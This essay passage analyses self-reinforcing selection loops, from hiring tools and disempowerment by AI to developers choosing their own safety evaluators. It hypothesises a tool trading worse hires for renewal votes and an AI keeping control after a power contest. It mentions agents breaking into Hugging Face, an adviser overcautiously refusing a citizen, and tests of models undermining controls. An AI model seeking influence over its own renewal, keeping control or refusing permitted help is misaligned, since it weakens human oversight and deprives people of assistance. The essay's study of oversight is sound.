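**Worse results now for influence later.** The most informative sign of agency would be a tool that trades worse results today for influence it can use later. A single bad hire does not show this, because a fixed bias towards supporters also leads to worse hires. The firm would have to test the tool on the same candidates with and without a staff vote on its renewal. If the tool passes over better candidates only when the staff will vote, the later vote is affecting its choices.

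Even this would not prove that the tool looks ahead. In Krueger and colleagues' unit tests, selection could produce such trades without foresight. A tool with a similar history could have learned to favour supporters whenever certain cues are present, such as a mention of an upcoming vote. A firm could distinguish habit from foresight by describing a kind of renewal that the tool had never met in training, such as one decided by the firm's suppliers. A habit tied to staff votes would not help the tool there, but a tool that plans would start favouring the suppliers' preferred candidates, provided it understood the new rule and judged the influence to be worth the sacrifice.

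## Whether machine loops are harder to break than human ones

How hard a loop is to break depends on several properties of the selector, some of which make machine loops easier to break and others harder. A party leader may fight to keep his post, while a screening tool without agency does nothing to keep its contract. But the tool may run in thousands of identical copies, and it doesn't age.

### Seven points of comparison

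The last column of the table is a rough judgement.

| | Human selectors | Machine selectors | Easier to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive to stay | Pay, status, belief in the cause | None in a fixed tool, but its vendor has one | Machine, slightly |
| Speed | Elections and promotions take years | Decisions take seconds, though the population may change slowly | Human |
| Identical copies | None | Any number | Human before anyone finds the fault, machine afterwards |
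| Visibility of criteria | People can hide or misremember their reasons | Hard to read but easy to test | Machine |
| Rivals inside the organisation | Common | None among copies of one model | Human |
| Mortality | Leaders retire and die | Versions end, but a product line may not | Human, if the loop depends on one person |
| Dependence on people who can refuse | High | Low in daily work | Human |

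A tool has no motive to stay in use, but this helps less than one might expect, because its vendor earns money from renewals and can lobby managers as hard as any incumbent. Michels also thought the leaders of his party stayed mostly because members could not replace them, and less because of ambition.

A loop can be slow even when its decisions are fast. Even if the tool in case (c) could rank every applicant within a minute, supporters would still need ten years to go from 50% to 68.5% of the staff, because only a fifth of the staff leave each year. A website's users can turn over much faster, so a loop there could repeat many times between two meetings of the board that is supposed to review it.

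Copies matter because their errors don't cancel out. Suppose 100 recruiters each do an equal share of a firm's hiring from a pool that is half supporters, and each is equally likely to hire 60% supporters or 40%. Supporters will then usually make up between 48% and 52% of all hires. If 100 copies of one tool do the hiring instead, the figure is either 60% or 40%. But once someone notices the skew, a single correction fixes every copy, while each recruiter would have to change separately.

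Organisations run by people usually contain someone who wants the leader's job, and in the printers' union such people formed a second party. Copies of one model contain no such opposition, so a rival has to come from another vendor. Even that rival may share the fault, just as some models from different vendors share a preference for AI prose.

A loop that depends on one person's following ends when that person dies or retires. Death and retirement do little to stop the loop Kanter described, in which managers promote people like themselves, because similar people replace the managers who leave. Software resembles the second case. OpenAI retired GPT-4o less than two years after its release, a short tenure by political standards, but the company's later models took over its work.

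### Testing, rerunning, altering and switching off

People can test a machine selector in ways that a party congress would not allow. They can give it the same applicant twice with one detail changed, or rerun last year's decisions under a different rule. Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 465,000 judgements by having pymetrics run hundreds of its models on the same applicants. Historians of the Soviet Communist Party had to wait until the 1990s for its archives, and they still can't rerun an appointment with a different candidate.

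A developer can also change or withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update. A firm can switch off a hiring tool just as easily, but if it has dismissed its recruiters and has records only of people the tool selected, it has nothing to replace the tool with.

Testing becomes harder as systems do more. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three outside researchers later investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to other AI agents. One of the researchers wrote that the output of this analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. People lose part of their advantage when they need machines to check a machine.

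### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not run without them. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also without trying, because every institution needs workers, taxpayers or customers. A state has much less reason to give its citizens a say if its taxes come from AI profits rather than from their work.

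The economic part of the argument starts with the United States, where consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and workers' pay has made up about 60% for more than a century. People therefore do most of the work and, by spending what they earn, decide most of what the economy produces. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and consumers would lose the money that lets them influence what is produced.

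Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to push firms to replace people with AI. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose to faster competitors. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, but training a human expert takes years. Employers pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but have few such obligations for software. People who think AI will soon do a job also have less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers makes automation more necessary.

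Trouble in one institution can also spread to others. Companies that profit from automation can spend their profits on lobbying and publicity, which brings laws and attitudes that favour more automation. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but lose their say over the economy's direction. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

None of this requires AI systems to want power, and Kulveit and colleagues don't think making each system do what its designer intends would be enough to prevent it. They point out that even brutal governments have depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, a limit that AI could remove.

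This process is an influence loop in the narrow sense where AI systems choose suppliers, staff or investments, as the paper predicts they will, and those choices favour organisations that rely on AI. Most of the process does not fit that description, because a firm that automates to save money would do so even if the software's choices had no effect on the software's own future. There is little direct evidence either way, since nobody has yet seen a society whose institutions could do without people.

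### Would owners and voters lose control?

Critics of this argument accept that people may stop doing most of the work, but deny that they would therefore lose control. Shareholders don't get their votes by working. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, a company's board could ask its system whether a proposed change would take away the board's power, and reject the change if so. Board members would only be protecting their own positions, so they wouldn't have to coordinate with other companies or care about humanity. Letting software make the decisions wouldn't matter much, as long as people decided how to spend the profits. Voters could also use AI advisers to protect their power.

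Defenders reply that groups this cautious would lose to less cautious ones. For example, two groups might each have an AI system. The first tells its system to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second gives the same instruction but requires that its people stay in charge throughout. If only the more powerful group survives, the first one wins, but its people are no longer in charge.

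The example depends on assumptions that the critics don't share. It assumes that the weaker group is wiped out, but most rivals in business and politics survive brief setbacks. It also assumes that the winning system keeps control afterwards, but a system that really served the people in its group would hand control back unless they had told it not to.

The defenders are more persuasive about the quality of advice. An AI adviser might correctly tell a citizen that only thorough government reform would protect her influence, then refuse to help because its developer had trained it to avoid anything that could destabilise a state. Chief executives and prime ministers are also less free than the critics assume. Much of what they do serves the organisation they lead, and those who slow it down may lose their jobs.

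If owners keep control of their AI systems, the more likely result is that power becomes concentrated among a few people, as Hadshar fears. That requires only that the systems obey their owners and that the owners no longer need other people's labour. For everyone to lose power, the owners would also have to lose control of their systems. The critics therefore seem right about which outcome is more likely, but people who own no AI company would lose power in both. They could no longer break a loop by refusing to work, which is one of the oldest ways to break one.

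### Letting in some of the rejected

The remaining remedies don't depend on strikes or resignations. One is to admit some rejected candidates at random, which weakens the selection tilt and shows the firm outcomes it would otherwise never see. The evidence for the second benefit is good, at least in models. In Ensign and colleagues' policing example, choosing where to send police by coin toss was enough to reveal the true crime rates.

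Hiring by lottery leads to some worse hires. If 80% of the people the tool picks and 60% of those it rejects would do well in the job, a firm that fills 20 of its 200 yearly vacancies by lottery makes about four fewer good hires a year.

The lottery does much less to stop the loop, as case (c) shows. There the tool does all the hiring, applicants mirror the staff, and the staff vote on renewing the tool. Suppose the tool accepts 30% of supporters and 20% of everyone else, and the firm now fills a tenth of its vacancies by lottery among the applicants it rejected. The supporters' share of new hires becomes

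h = 0.9 × 1.5s/(1 + 0.5s) + 0.1 × 0.7s/(0.8 − 0.1s)

where the last fraction is their share of the rejected. Supporters still approach 100% of the staff, only more slowly, because the rejected applicants also come from a pool that increasingly resembles the staff.

The firm could instead draw that tenth at random from suitable people in the wider workforce, half of whom are supporters. Then

h = 0.9 × 1.5s/(1 + 0.5s) + 0.1 × 0.5

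The share stops changing when h = s, which gives s² − 0.75s − 0.1 = 0 and a new end point of 86.6%.

| Supporters' share of staff | No remedy | A tenth by lottery among the rejected | A tenth by lottery from the wider workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 10 years | 68.5% | 66.3% | 65.5% |
| After 20 years | 82.1% | 78.9% | 75.3% |
| In the long run | 100% | 100% | 86.6% |

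The tool still wins every vote in all three versions. Even if the firm drew half its hires from the wider workforce, supporters would level off at 59.3%, a comfortable majority. A lottery can help remove the tool only if voters look at how the people the tool rejected have performed and are willing to change their minds.

### Using several unrelated selectors

A firm can also divide its hiring among several tools. If three tools each fill a third of the vacancies, and only one favours its own supporters, who make up half the pool, then those supporters make up 53.3% of new hires, compared with 60% if that tool filled every vacancy. The firm can also compare each tool with the others.

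Xu and colleagues' panel of three models is some evidence that combining selectors works, though added noise may explain part of its success. To combine selectors, a firm has to pay for several tools and make enough hires through each to compare them.

This remedy fails when the selectors only look unrelated. Three vendors may build on the same language model or train on similar data. If all three tools favor the same people, the figure returns to 60%, and the firm may feel safer than it should because three tools agreed.

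### Fixed terms and competition

Under a fixed term, a tool's contract ends on a set date and the tool must compete with rivals for the next one. This can weaken the link between the population the tool has changed and the tool's influence. Support for one tool may not carry over to another, so replacing the tool can make years of accumulated support useless.

There is little direct evidence. The English unions that rotated their delegates eventually gave up the practice. Context swapping, the nearest equivalent in machine learning, worked in Krueger and colleagues' unit tests but failed in their simulated news feed. The unions' experience also shows the main drawback of rotation, which is that it removes selectors just as they have learned the job. A firm that changes tools must also retrain its staff and connect the new tool to its other software.

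A competition to replace a hiring tool can unfairly favor the current one even if nobody rigs it. The firm's records cover people the current tool selected, so a rival that would have chosen others can't show how they would have performed. If managers hired through the current tool judge the competition, they may write requirements that match its strengths. The current vendor may also win with a new version that has the same bias.

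The length of the term matters too, because a long one gives supporters time to accumulate, as the five-year contract in the hiring example did. But a very short term may reward tools that please people quickly over those that choose well.

### Renewal by people the system did not select

The firm could also take the renewal decision away from people who owe their jobs to the tool, for example by giving the vote to an outside board.

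An employer could even find independent voters among its own staff by combining this remedy with the lottery. An employer with 1,000 staff might hire 20 people a year at random from the wider workforce. If a fifth of these random hires leave each year, their number settles at 100. About half of them support the tool, however one-sided the other 900 staff become. A lottery among rejected applicants would not work as well, because that pool changes along with the staff.

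The case for this remedy rests mainly on reasoning about how the loop works, since nobody seems to have tried it on a screening tool. Its drawback is that outsiders know less about the work and need time and good records to judge it. It can also fail because the position itself influences whoever holds it. Soviet provincial secretaries backed Stalin because of the problems their jobs gave them, even when he had not picked them for loyalty. A randomly chosen employee who works with the tool every day may likewise come to depend on it.

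The most direct way for a review to fail is for the organisation under review to choose the reviewers. This is now a practical risk in the oversight of AI developers.

### Who chooses the evaluators

Outside evaluators affect how much customers and governments trust an AI developer. If developers choose their own evaluators, they can increase their own influence through those choices, even without corruption. Suppose half of all evaluators are lenient, and each year developers renew 90% of the lenient ones and 70% of the strict ones. After five years, 78% of the remaining evaluators are lenient, even if none of them softened a report.

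In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He named the nonprofit METR as an example of such an evaluator and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that a bank supervisor's authority comes from the state, whereas Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

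Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that METR's access had begun. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works under tighter terms and needs approval to publish.

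These substantial rights make it harder to hide an unfavourable finding. But Anthropic still chose METR and SecureBio, and it decides which evaluators get more access later.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and decides on requests for further access.

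| Evaluator | Who chose it | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Close to that of the company's risk assessment staff | Narrow redactions, open to public challenge |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Anthropic | One part of a risk report | Needs the company's approval |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | OpenAI | Six people for four months, with staff contacts that OpenAI selects | Redactions of confidential information, and restrictions on using what staff say |
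| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Redactions, and no results on models that OpenAI has not released |

The assessors did win some protections. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the limits of its work. Apollo's pilot is also unusually relevant to influence loops, because it will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

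Goodfire's role is further from an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He welcomes the four assessments as valuable but concludes that they don't fulfill Altman's promise.

Assessors' access to staff is a particular weakness. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replies that assessors may ask to speak to people not yet on its approved list, and that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet.

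Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

In a feedback loop, how the next evaluator is chosen matters more than the terms the current one works under. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so OpenAI can settle them after seeing how the pilot went. OpenAI therefore controls a reward that Transluce, its reviewer, would like, though this is not evidence that Transluce will hold back.

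The White House accord, which six technology companies signed on September 29, also leaves this choice with the companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments, including outside evaluation. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Each company is to have an independent board committee that receives the evaluators' reports. If that committee also hired and dismissed the evaluators, managers would have less control over the people examining their work, but the company would still choose its own evaluators.

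State law could go further by making outside review compulsory. But in legislation such as Illinois's SB 315, requiring an audit would not by itself break the loop. The law would also have to stop developers from choosing their auditors or dismissing them for unwelcome reports.

Leicht proposes in *send them in* that the government permanently place people from a third-party organisation inside AI companies. These overseers could read internal messages, inspect logs and ask to speak to executives. This would take the decision away from developers, but it would give officials a power they could misuse, and a government that favours the industry might itself choose lenient overseers.

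A less centralised version would combine several of the remedies for the hiring tool. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign qualified evaluators by lottery for fixed terms. A developer could object to a conflict of interest but could not pick the replacement. The shortage of evaluators would be a serious problem at first, because a lottery among a handful of organisations that know the companies well would give evaluators only limited independence. METR, for example, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.
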